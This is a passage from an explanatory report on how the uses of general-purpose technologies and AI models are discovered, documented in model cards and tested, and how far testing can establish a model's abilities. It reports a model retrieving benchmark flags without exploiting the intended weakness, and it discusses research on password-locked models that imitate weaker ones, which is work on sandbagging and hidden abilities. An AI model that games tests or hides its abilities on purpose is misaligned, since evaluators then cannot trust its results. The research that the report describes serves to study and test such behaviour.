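which is largest when t = z. If the technology becomes twice as good, it pays the hospital to do twice as much inventive work, and the net gain rises fourfold. So each improvement gives users a reason to look for more uses, and the maker can't list these in advance because nobody has yet done the work of finding them.

### Lasers, radios and jet engines

Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser because light had never mattered to telephones and they saw little in it for the company. Rosenberg points out that the best transatlantic telephone cable in 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, while the first to use lasers and optical fibre, in 1988, could carry 40,000. The lawyers' doubts were partly reasonable, since a laser was no use to a telephone company without good optical fibre, and fibre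 was still too primitive in the early 1960s.

Guglielmo Marconi, who invented the radio, expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to use it for private messages where nobody could run a wire. A later leader of the broadcasting industry could think of no regular use for public broadcasts except Sunday sermons. When Bell Labs announced the transistor, the New York Times suggested that it might improve hearing aids.

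In other cases, people misjudged how good a technology would become. In 1940, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called a gas turbine for aircraft impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year, the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, saw almost no market for computers in the late 1940s. Rosenberg thinks Watson might have been about right if computers had stayed as they were, with 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes filling a huge room.

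In 1956 the computer pioneer Howard Aiken said that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the right logic for department store bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". This was a strange mistake, because Alan Turing had twenty years earlier described a machine that could imitate any other. Evidently an expert can miss a machine's practical uses even when a proof of what it can do is available.

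Rosenberg calls these cases anecdotes and says he deliberately chose them from the most important innovations of the twentieth century. His selection leaves out inventions that people used just as their makers planned, and the many that failed. The cases are good evidence that well-informed people can badly misjudge a major technology, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Forty years to rearrange a factory

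Electricity is the best-studied case of slow discovery. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Dynamos were available from the early 1880s, but Rosenberg reports that only 25% of American factories used electric power in 1910. Many of those had only added motors to the old arrangement, with each motor turning a shaft for a group of machines.

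The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, instead of lining them up under a shaft. They could build lighter, single-storey factories because the walls no longer had to support the shafts. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers the energy savings less important than the extra output factories got from the same labour and capital.

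All this took about forty years. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 article that compared the dynamo with the computer. Companies were reluctant to scrap factories that still worked, so the early adopters were mostly new industries building their first plants. Electricity also became much cheaper only after about 1914, according to David and Wright. Electric motors supplied just over half of the power in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Over that decade, output relative to labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year, after about three decades of growth below 1%. David and Wright attribute this growth only partly to electricity, since wages had also risen sharply after mass immigration from Europe ended, and companies had new reasons to use workers efficiently.

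### Off-label drugs

A drug regulator does something close to what Drexler hoped for with AI services, because it approves a product for a stated use after seeing tests of that use. In the United States, companies may market a drug only for uses the Food and Drug Administration has approved. But once a drug is on sale for one use, doctors may legally prescribe it to any patient for any other use, according to *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making*. This is called off-label prescribing.

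Doctors and researchers have found many uses for drugs after their release. Rosenberg gives the example of beta-blockers, which companies introduced for two heart conditions. Doctors now use them for more than twenty conditions, including high blood pressure, bleeding in the gut and alcoholism.

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* found that about 21% of the use of 160 widely prescribed drugs in 2001 was off-label, or roughly 150 million cases. For gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, the figure was 83%. About 73% of the off-label use, and so about 15% of all use of these drugs, had little or no scientific support. New uses can also appear quickly. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites research in which off-label use made up as much as 43% of a new drug's prescriptions within six months of approval, though it says comprehensive measurements are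 scarce.

Good discoveries may spread too slowly. Doctors who find new uses for drugs are an example of what Eric von Hippel studies, which is users improving or reinventing products for themselves. Von Hippel, DeMonaco and de Jong point out in *Market failure in the diffusion of clinician-developed innovations* that a doctor who finds a valuable use can help their own patients but often has very little incentive to tell other doctors about it.

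Regulation may reduce off-label prescribing that lacks good evidence. China passed a law in 2021 that allows off-label prescribing if there is good medical evidence for it. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reports that in one hospital's obstetrics department, the proportion of off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 30% to 9% for inpatients and from 8% to 3% for outpatients between early 2021 and early 2022. A before-and-after comparison in a single department can't establish that the law caused the decline.

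### Do general AI models qualify?

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) argued that large language models are a general-purpose technology. "GPT" in the title stands for both "general-purpose technology" and "generative pre-trained transformer", the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

The researchers used a US database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. People experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models sorted the tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needed without making the result worse, and GPT-4 separately did the same. A task counted as directly exposed if the model could do this through an ordinary chat window, and as indirectly exposed if someone would first have to build extra software around the model. The researchers then combined the two groups of tasks in three ways.

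| What counts as exposed | Share of tasks, rated by people | Share of tasks, rated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure only | 15% | 14% |
| Direct exposure plus half of indirect exposure | 31% | 35% |
| Direct and indirect exposure | 47% | 56% |

On the middle measure, about 80% of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19% had jobs in which at least half were. The 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimates that models with simple interfaces could affect over half the tasks in 1.8% of jobs, and that this share rises to just over 46% with current and likely future software.

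That gap estimates how much complementary invention could add, so it is the most relevant figure here, but it is also the weakest because the raters had to imagine software that did not yet exist. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their raters came from too few occupations to judge unfamiliar jobs well, and that barbers were rated as fairly highly exposed. On direct exposure, the human ratings matched GPT-4's about 81% of the time, only modestly above the 75% or so expected if two raters each picked 15% of the tasks at random.

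The method also assumes that people know what the models can do. Eloundou and colleagues, who studied how the technology's uses will spread, say that their estimates could be wrong if new capabilities are discovered.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, cite a warning by Yin, Vu and Persico that such measures of exposure depend heavily on their assumptions. Bresnahan, who helped to define general-purpose technologies, wrote in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024) that the early commercial uses of AI were narrow but extremely profitable, and that AI would need some new innovations to become a general-purpose technology across many sectors. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, had already proposed calling AI a "large technical system" instead.

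*Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a more recent OECD working paper, concludes that generative AI appears to meet all three conditions, though the evidence is early and productivity gains may take time. Baily and colleagues agree, but call their own evidence suggestive. They cite Census Bureau data showing that about 17% of American firms used AI in March 2026. By December, Fortune was reporting a Census figure of a quarter.

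Baily and colleagues list several examples of complementary invention: ChatGPT's chat window, programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, software that connects models to robots, and agents that handle medical paperwork. Most of these come from AI developers or other technology companies. The theory is about invention in the sectors that adopt a technology, and there is less evidence of it there. Companies in healthcare, finance and electricity supply were experimenting with ways to cut costs, but regulation, expense and a shortage of skills often held them back, and some attempts had so far been disappointing.

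General models probably qualify as general-purpose technologies, since they are widely used and improving fast, and the software industry, at least, has built a great deal on them. But the label is loose. David and Wright complained in 1999 that economists had applied it to so many things, from waterwheels to flexible manufacturing, that the concept might be getting out of hand. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* warns that research has concentrated on what these technologies share, although their differences affect how people adopt them.

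### Unknown uses and unknown abilities

People knew what lasers and electric motors could do before they found out how best to use them. Albert Einstein had worked out the physics behind the laser by 1916, about 45 years before anyone built one. The Bell lawyers believed the device would work but didn't see what a telephone company would do with it. Factory owners likewise knew that a motor could turn a machine, but they hadn't yet found a better way to design a factory. GPT-3 was different because when Sharif Shameem got it to write web pages, he showed an ability that apparently even OpenAI hadn't known about.

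Drugs are a closer precedent. Aspirin had been on sale for nearly a century before researchers established that it reduces heart attacks by thinning the blood. It had been doing this all along, though nobody had developed it for that purpose. So AI is not the first technology with important abilities that its makers didn't know about, which supports the view that late discovery is normal.

That history is less reassuring for AI models, because most of Rosenberg's examples are benefits that people were slow to notice. A delay of a few years in thinking of broadcasting makes the public wait for concerts. But if nobody notices that a model can break into computers, a criminal may be the first to find out.

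People can also start using a newly discovered capability much sooner with a language model. Lasers could not carry telephone calls across the Atlantic until engineers had developed suitable fibre and laid a cable. Anyone who had access to GPT-3 and read Shameem's tweet could try the same thing that day. Reorganising a hospital around AI may well take decades, as reorganising factories around electricity did, but a person who wants a model to write an exploit doesn't have to reorganise anything.

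General models also differ from most earlier general-purpose technologies in how much of their generality can carry over into a product, which matters for Drexler's argument. Electric motors have many uses, but a company that puts one in a fan knows that the fan can only blow air. If a company puts a general model in a translation service, the service may still be able to write programs.

Off-label prescribing is the best evidence that people can live with products whose uses go well beyond the approved ones. It works as well as it does partly because a licensed doctor, who is responsible for the patient's safety, decides on each new use, and because researchers can count prescriptions from records. Even so, most off-label use in 2001 had little evidence behind it. Anthropic placed a similar check on a model by giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. A public chatbot has no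 equivalent of the doctor, so its developer learns about new uses mainly by studying what people ask it to do.

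## Do statements of intended use match what models are used for?

Statements of intended use for general models mostly do not match what the models are used for. Developers either describe the intended uses so broadly that almost anything fits, or leave them out and list what users must not do. Such statements work better for narrow models, which researchers had in mind when they proposed the standard form.

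### The model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, recommended that developers publish a one- or two-page document with each trained model. This model card would cover who made the model, what data they used and how well it works for different groups of people. Under "Intended Use", the developer fills in three fields:

- Primary intended uses are the tasks the developer had in mind, as broad or narrow as the developer likes.
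- Primary intended users might be hobbyists, for example, or businesses.
- Out-of-scope uses are ones that people might wrongly try. Mitchell and colleagues took this idea partly from warning labels on food and toys.

The 2026 paper *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* still used these fields. The fields record what the developer envisioned during development, so a use that someone discovers later will be missing unless the developer updates the card.

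One of the two example cards is for a network that decides whether a face in a photograph is smiling. Its intended uses include finding smiling photos and describing pictures to blind people. The card excludes detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training photos had judged only whether a face appeared to be smiling. The other card is for a classifier that predicts whether readers will find a comment toxic. Its developers meant it to help human moderators and excluded fully automatic moderation.

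Neither excluded use needs a new ability. Someone who used the smile detector to measure happiness would get the same output as anyone else and misinterpret it. So for a narrow classifier, the out-of-scope field is mainly a warning about how far to trust a known ability.

In comparison with the smile detector's card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same general model with different safeguards.

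| | Smile detector | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One page | More than 200 pages |
| Intended uses | Three kinds of application | No separate section |
| Excluded uses | Detecting emotion | Listed in a separate Usage Policy |
| Test results | Four error rates, by age and gender | Dozens of tests of risks, behaviour and abilities |

Much of Anthropic's document reports what the company found by testing. For example, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Nobody intended that use, and a card limited to Mitchell and colleagues' three fields might not have mentioned the ability.

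The developers also commit to different things in the two documents. The smile detector's developers made claims about accuracy that a buyer could check with a set of labelled photos. Anthropic makes many such claims, but also describes safeguards and limits on access, and names its Irish subsidiary as the model's provider in the European Economic Area. Anthropic does not promise that the model is suitable for any particular job.

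Google still fills in the intended-use field. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists uses including "helping with real-world complexity", which covers almost any request. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) gives coding, agentic workflows and "multi-week enterprise processes" as examples, and refers readers to an older model's card for the limitations. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* is more specific, probably because that model has a narrower job, making and editing videos. In that card, Google acknowledges that the model has trouble rendering text perfectly and keeping a video consistent through edits.

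### CLIP, a model with no approved deployment

In January 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that judges how well a piece of text matches a picture. CLIP turns the picture and the text into two lists of numbers, called embeddings. Training makes the embeddings of a picture and its own caption point in similar directions. If u is the picture's embedding and v is the text's, the match between them is

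similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. To classify a photo, a user can compare it with "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and pick the better match.

OpenAI's *Model Card* describes CLIP as a research tool, mainly for AI researchers. It puts every deployed use, "whether commercial or not", out of scope for the time being. OpenAI explained that CLIP's performance depended heavily on the categories a user chose, so each use would need its own tests. Some uses in surveillance and facial recognition are "always out-of-scope", however well the model performs.

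People soon began using CLIP to steer image generators, as Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) recount in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*. A program would produce a picture, have CLIP score it against the user's description, and adjust the picture to raise the score. Ramesh and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, then built the image generator DALL·E 2 around CLIP. One network turns a caption y into a CLIP image embedding z, and a second network turns the embedding into a picture x:

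P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y).

CLIP stays unchanged while the two networks train. OpenAI deployed the system as the DALL·E 2 Preview in 2022, just over a year after it ruled out deployed uses of CLIP.

OpenAI arguably did not ignore its own card for CLIP. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, gives about 650 million captioned pictures as the training data for the CLIP model in DALL·E 2, whereas the original CLIP had 400 million. The model in DALL·E 2 was therefore probably a different version. OpenAI also published a separate analysis of the preview's risks, which was roughly the kind of study it had asked for in the card.

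Stable Diffusion, another image generator from 2022, did use a CLIP model that OpenAI had released. *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, by CompVis, the research group that developed the generator, names the version of CLIP that processes the user's prompt. People and programs downloaded that version from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, about 6.4 million times in one month of summer 2026. The download count doesn't measure how many products contain it, since one automated system may download the same file many times.

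CLIP also helped filter the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) started with about 50 billion pictures from the web and used CLIP to compare each one with its caption. They discarded pictures with English captions if the similarity was below 0.28, and all others if it was below 0.26, which left 5.85 billion. CompVis trained Stable Diffusion on parts of this set.

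Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, argue that filtering a dataset with CLIP in this way is a deployed use of CLIP if the filtered data go into a deployed model. The filter affects what that model learns, even though it never runs inside the product. In DataComp, a dataset built similarly, they found that CLIP was more likely to exclude material associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men, and more likely to keep material from Western countries. The effects on users could be much the same whether or not we call the filter "deployed".

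Each group in this chain had recommended its work only for research. OpenAI did so for CLIP, and Schuhmann and colleagues advised against using their dataset in deployed systems without careful study. CompVis said Stable Diffusion was intended for research, though its examples of research included applications in creative tools. CompVis copied the model card's section on misuse from the card for another model, DALL-E Mini. Hong and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, another generator trained on CLIP-filtered data, each had tens of millions of users.

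Researchers have also adapted CLIP for a task that OpenAI apparently meant to exclude permanently. *CLIP-ReID* (2022) uses CLIP to recognise the same person or vehicle in pictures from different surveillance cameras, and *Beyond Pedestrians* (2026) builds on this work using video. These research papers don't show that anyone has deployed such a system with CLIP.

Filtering a dataset was a new use of the ability OpenAI had trained CLIP to have. Image generation is a less clear case. CLIP can't produce images itself, but its embeddings turned out to contain enough information for another network to produce a picture from them.

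### Most cards exclude nothing

CLIP's model card was unusually explicit. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had cards, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, 17% on limitations and 15% on evaluation.

The researchers used software to group the sentences in each section by topic. Among the cards with a section on uses, 58% described what the model was for. Only 8% mentioned misuse or out-of-scope uses, compared with 45% for the 100 most downloaded models. These figures somewhat understate how often developers gave warnings, because some put them under limitations instead. Still, for most of these models, the developer stated no limits on use that a deployer could break.

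Adding a detailed card may make a model more popular. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 models that had short ones or none. Weekly downloads hardly changed for the first batch of 26 models but rose by 29% for the second batch of 16. The researchers suggest that an American holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. Even if the cards do attract users, those users may not follow the advice in them.

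These data are from just before ChatGPT's release, and practice may have improved since.

### What people do with chatbots

Developers can directly study how people use a hosted chatbot, because the conversations pass through their computers. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool for doing this without staff reading the conversations. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details, then software groups similar summaries and the model names the groups. Clio can find uses that nobody thought to list, because its groups come from the conversations. In a study of a million conversations with Claude, the largest group was web and mobile app development, at about 10%. Smaller groups included interpreting dreams, getting crossword hints and playing Dungeons & Dragons.

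The largest published study of ChatGPT used categories chosen in advance. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues had language models classify about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. According to Empirical Economics of AI, a site that summarises such research, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% between June 2024 and June 2025. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the main topics:

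- Practical guidance made up about 29% of use, including tutoring at about 10%.
- Seeking information rose from 14% to 24%.
- Writing fell from 36% to 24%.

Anthropic publishes a regular report on how Claude is used, the Economic Index. For the March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) studied a week of use in February. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* puts the sample at a million conversations. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic Economic Index shows Claude usage diversifying across lower-wage tasks* reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude's website, down from 24% in November 2025. Questions about sport, home maintenance and which product to buy had become more common. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) began sampling often enough to track use by the hour and added a classifier for what each conversation produced.

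Three topics cover 78% of ChatGPT messages, while ten tasks cover only 19% of Claude's traffic. Much of the difference probably comes from the ChatGPT categories being broader. "Practical guidance", for example, could include both fixing a tap and planning a wedding, while the Economic Index counts much narrower tasks.

The same problem arises when comparing observed uses with documented ones. Developers had clearly named coding, one of the largest uses of Claude. It is on Google's list for Gemini 3.5 Flash and has its own tests in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic's tests also cover healthcare and professional work, but no heading covers home maintenance or choosing a product. These uses would fit Google's phrase about real-world complexity, but so would nearly any other use, so the phrase can't be wrong and doesn't help a deployer.

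Narrower statements can go out of date as models improve. In its 2019 model card for GPT-2, OpenAI did not support uses that needed the generated text to be true, because the model could not distinguish fact from fiction. Seeking information now accounts for about a quarter of ChatGPT use. The warning was good advice for GPT-2, a much weaker model, but nobody could have used it to predict how people would use its successors.

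Usage figures also reveal little about rare but dangerous uses. If ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day, a use that makes up 0.01% of them still accounts for 250,000. The figures don't measure abilities either, because people may ask a model for things it does badly and don't ask for abilities that nobody has thought of.

### Documented abilities that are absent

A system may also lack abilities that its documentation describes. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji and colleagues argue that people debating AI policy too often assume that products work. They describe several kinds of failure, including impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, breakdowns after release, and false or exaggerated claims by sellers.

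The health software company Epic, for example, built a model to warn hospitals when a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 27,697 patients at a Michigan hospital. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

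Epic's model had only one task, but that did not guarantee that it could do the task well. A deployer who sees only the developer's results may not know whether the tests resembled the deployer's conditions. Mitchell and colleagues warned that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and recommended outside audits as well.

### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act gives legal weight to a developer's description of what its system is for. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, according to the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Many of the Act's strictest rules apply only to systems with a high-risk purpose, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Providers of these systems must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so they can't avoid all responsibility for it by forbidding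 it in the instructions.

General models don't fit this scheme well, because their providers often intend no particular use. The Act therefore puts them in a separate category, defined by the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Since August 2025, their providers have had duties that apply whatever a customer does with the model. For example, they must document the model's intended tasks and acceptable-use policy, and give information about its capabilities and limits to companies that build on it. Providers of models that pose systemic risks have further duties, including testing.

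A company that buys a general chatbot service for drafting emails and then uses it to rank job applicants has changed the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one. The Act therefore treats the company as the provider of a high-risk system, whereas a doctor who prescribes a drug off-label does not legally become its manufacturer. The company's duties then include risk management, technical documentation and arrangements for human oversight.

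The original provider must normally supply information and technical access, but it doesn't have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This gives providers a reason to exclude high-risk uses even when their models would be good at them. A deployer can learn from such an exclusion who will be responsible, but can't infer that the model lacks the ability.

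The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

### Licences that restrict use

A developer can also write restrictions on use into a licence, which gives them more legal force than a recommendation on a card. OpenAI did not do this with CLIP. It released the code under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use and uses that the card discouraged.

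Stable Diffusion has a newer type of licence, called OpenRAIL-M. The licence forbids uses such as exploiting children or giving medical advice, and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions. But it allows commercial use, so it too was more permissive than the model card, where CompVis had said the model was intended for research only.

Limits on use are difficult to enforce once anyone can download a model. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model for military use, which Meta's terms prohibited. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it could not take back the copies. Within days, Meta changed the permitted uses of the same model, announcing that it would make Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors.

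A developer that keeps the model on its own computers has more control, because it can refuse requests and close accounts. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5.1, for instance, block many requests about cybersecurity. The company accepts that they will also block some harmless ones.

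## How much can testing establish about what a model can do?

Testing can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which was enough to show that it could. If it had failed every time, the institute would have learned only that ten attempts with its prompts, tools and time limit had not worked.

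Even a success can mislead if the model got the result without doing what the task was meant to test. In ExploitGym, a model must retrieve a hidden piece of text to show that it has broken into a program. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview retrieved the text on 226 tasks, but on 69 of them it had not used the weakness the task was about, so its score was 157. ExploitBench runs the most advanced exploits several times with the computer's memory arranged differently, so a model can't succeed by copying in a memory address it happened to see. A success that passes checks like these is strong evidence that the model has the capability, but a failure is harder to interpret because a different prompt might have worked.

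### What 300 failures prove

Suppose a company wants to know how often its translation service writes a computer program in ordinary use. A tester picks 300 customer requests at random, runs them, and gets no programs. If each request has a probability p of producing one, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

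If a model fails a task in all 300 independent attempts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 1%. For any large number n of failures with no successes, the bound is roughly 3/n.

If the service handles a million requests a day, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 programs a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 300 trials can't show that. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the service would write about 100 programs a day, yet a tester would still see 300 failures in a row about 97% of the time. To bring the bound down to one program a day, the tester would need about 3 million trials without a success.

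The bound also offers little protection against a persistent user. If each request has a 1% chance of working, a user who makes 300 requests has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

All this assumes that the trials are independent and that the test requests resemble the real ones. A tester learns less from 300 rewordings of one question than from 300 different questions. The bound also applies only to the prompts, tools and budget used in the test. When Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list, two of them failed to write a working prompt, but a third succeeded. Running the two failed prompts a million times would have produced an extremely tight bound, even though the model could reverse lists when given the working prompt.

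### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

Some failures are closer to success than others, so a tester who only counts successes loses information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that information to estimate what a model will do over many more requests than the tester can run. The method predicts what the same model will do when more people use it, unlike earlier scaling laws, which predict the abilities of a larger model.

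For each test request, researchers can measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a specified behaviour. A model that refuses a request almost every time may still comply once in 10,000 answers. Researchers can estimate this chance by sampling many answers, or they can calculate the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful sentence.

Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that one request in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

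−log Q(n) = c / n^k,

where they fit the constants c and k to the ten riskiest requests in the test. Some made-up figures show what this means. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The formula then gives:

| Number of requests | Likely elicitation probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
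| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but the measured probabilities would still indicate trouble at a million requests.

The team, mostly from Anthropic, tried this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

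In another experiment, closer to a deployer's problem, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave Claude different jobs and personalities, and forecast whether any of them would make it choose, for example, a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. When no instructions in the test had pushed the probability of such an answer above 50%, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points.

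A model can also be likely to give a harmful answer at least once across many requests, even if the risk from each request is very small. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

These forecasts depend on future requests coming from the same mix as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study users who change their requests after seeing what the model does, and their simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. The method also requires someone to specify the behaviour to measure. A company can use it to estimate how often its translator is likely to write programs, but only if someone has thought to test for that.

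### How testers look for a model's best performance

A run of failures is better evidence of inability if the tester tried hard to get a success. METR (2024), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published guidelines for doing this. They aim to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further improvement, since users may try many approaches that the tester did not. The procedure is roughly as follows:

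1. Train the model to follow instructions and use tools, if it can't already, and give it the best scaffolding available. At a minimum, it should be able to reason in steps, use a command line and manage tasks that are too long for its context.
2. Run it on a set of practice tasks and read the records to find out why it failed.
3. Fix what can be fixed and repeat, until all the major causes of failure have had attention or at least the five most important have.
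4. Run it on a separate set of test tasks.
5. Look for warning signs. Low scores on easy tasks suggest a faulty set-up, and much higher scores on the practice tasks suggest that the testers fitted their set-up too closely to them.
6. Write a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so.

Most of the judgement goes into deciding why the model failed. METR sorts failures into three kinds:

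- A spurious failure has little to do with ability and is easy to fix. The software may have cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds. Testers can fix these even during the final test, or simply count the run as a success.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Testers try to fix these on the practice tasks but let them stand in the final test.
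- A trade-off is a failure that testers could easily fix for one task at the risk of causing trouble on others. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

A capability test can count a refusal as a success, because a refusal reflects what the model tends to do rather than what it can do.

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. Testers may also lack time for the procedure. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the abilities of OpenAI's o1 after about ten days, because small changes to the scaffolding kept raising its scores and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

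Testers can't find the best scaffolding once and reuse it for every model, because the same change to the software in Epoch AI's board game test helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Claude Fable 5.

Test results also depend on the number of attempts. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. Cheng and colleagues allowed eight attempts on SCONE-bench, in which models try to steal simulated money from programs that hold cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 vulnerabilities, but some of the others might have done so with 80 attempts.

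Whether a tester should give a model many attempts at a task depends on what a real user could do with them. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, recommends many attempts where they suit the threat being tested, as with code. A criminal can run an exploit, see that it doesn't work and ask for another, but someone with ten sets of instructions for making a dangerous chemical, nine of them wrong, would find it harder to tell which to follow.

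### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Testers normally can't tell how fully they have elicited a model's abilities, because they don't know everything the model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance when given the password.

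This definition of a hidden ability excludes abilities that the prompt supplies. For example, a model has a hidden ability to translate French if it can do so when told to act as a professional translator, but not if it needs a French dictionary in the prompt.

The researchers locked models on programming, school and competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on good answers recovered most of the hidden performance, often with a single example on tasks that needed long answers and with a few hundred on MMLU. One probable reason for the difference is that a multiple-choice answer is only a letter, so each example contains less information.

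After fine-tuning on problems from one subject, models often did well on other subjects too, even ones that the researchers had locked with a different password. This is encouraging for testers, who could perhaps bring out a dangerous skill by training on harmless examples.

Fine-tuning worked less well with poor examples. When the answers came from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their true ability, however many examples they had. This is a serious problem for testing the strongest models, because if a model can do something better than any person, nobody can write good examples of it.

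Testers who can recognise a good answer but can't write one can use reinforcement learning instead. Greenblatt and colleagues had a locked model attempt problems and trained it on its successes. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked badly for mathematics when the model was imitating a very weak one, because it rarely reached a correct answer that training could reward.

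A lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo, so the researchers also trained tiny networks with the lock in place from the beginning. They could still unlock these networks, but doing so took two to four times as many examples. Abilities that nobody deliberately hid may still be harder to find, since the researchers had first trained most of their models to be especially good at the hidden task.

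These experiments tested fine-tuning, and the locks were not designed to resist clever prompts. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), it found that both could bring out hidden abilities, but that only fine-tuning worked for writing code. A third approach, steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity, failed.

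Le and colleagues found a version of steering that works. As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. The researchers compare these numbers when the model is answering well and when it is answering badly, and find the direction v in which they differ most on average. Then, in a few chosen layers, they replace the position along that direction with its value from the good answers, t:

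new h = h − (h · v)v + tv.

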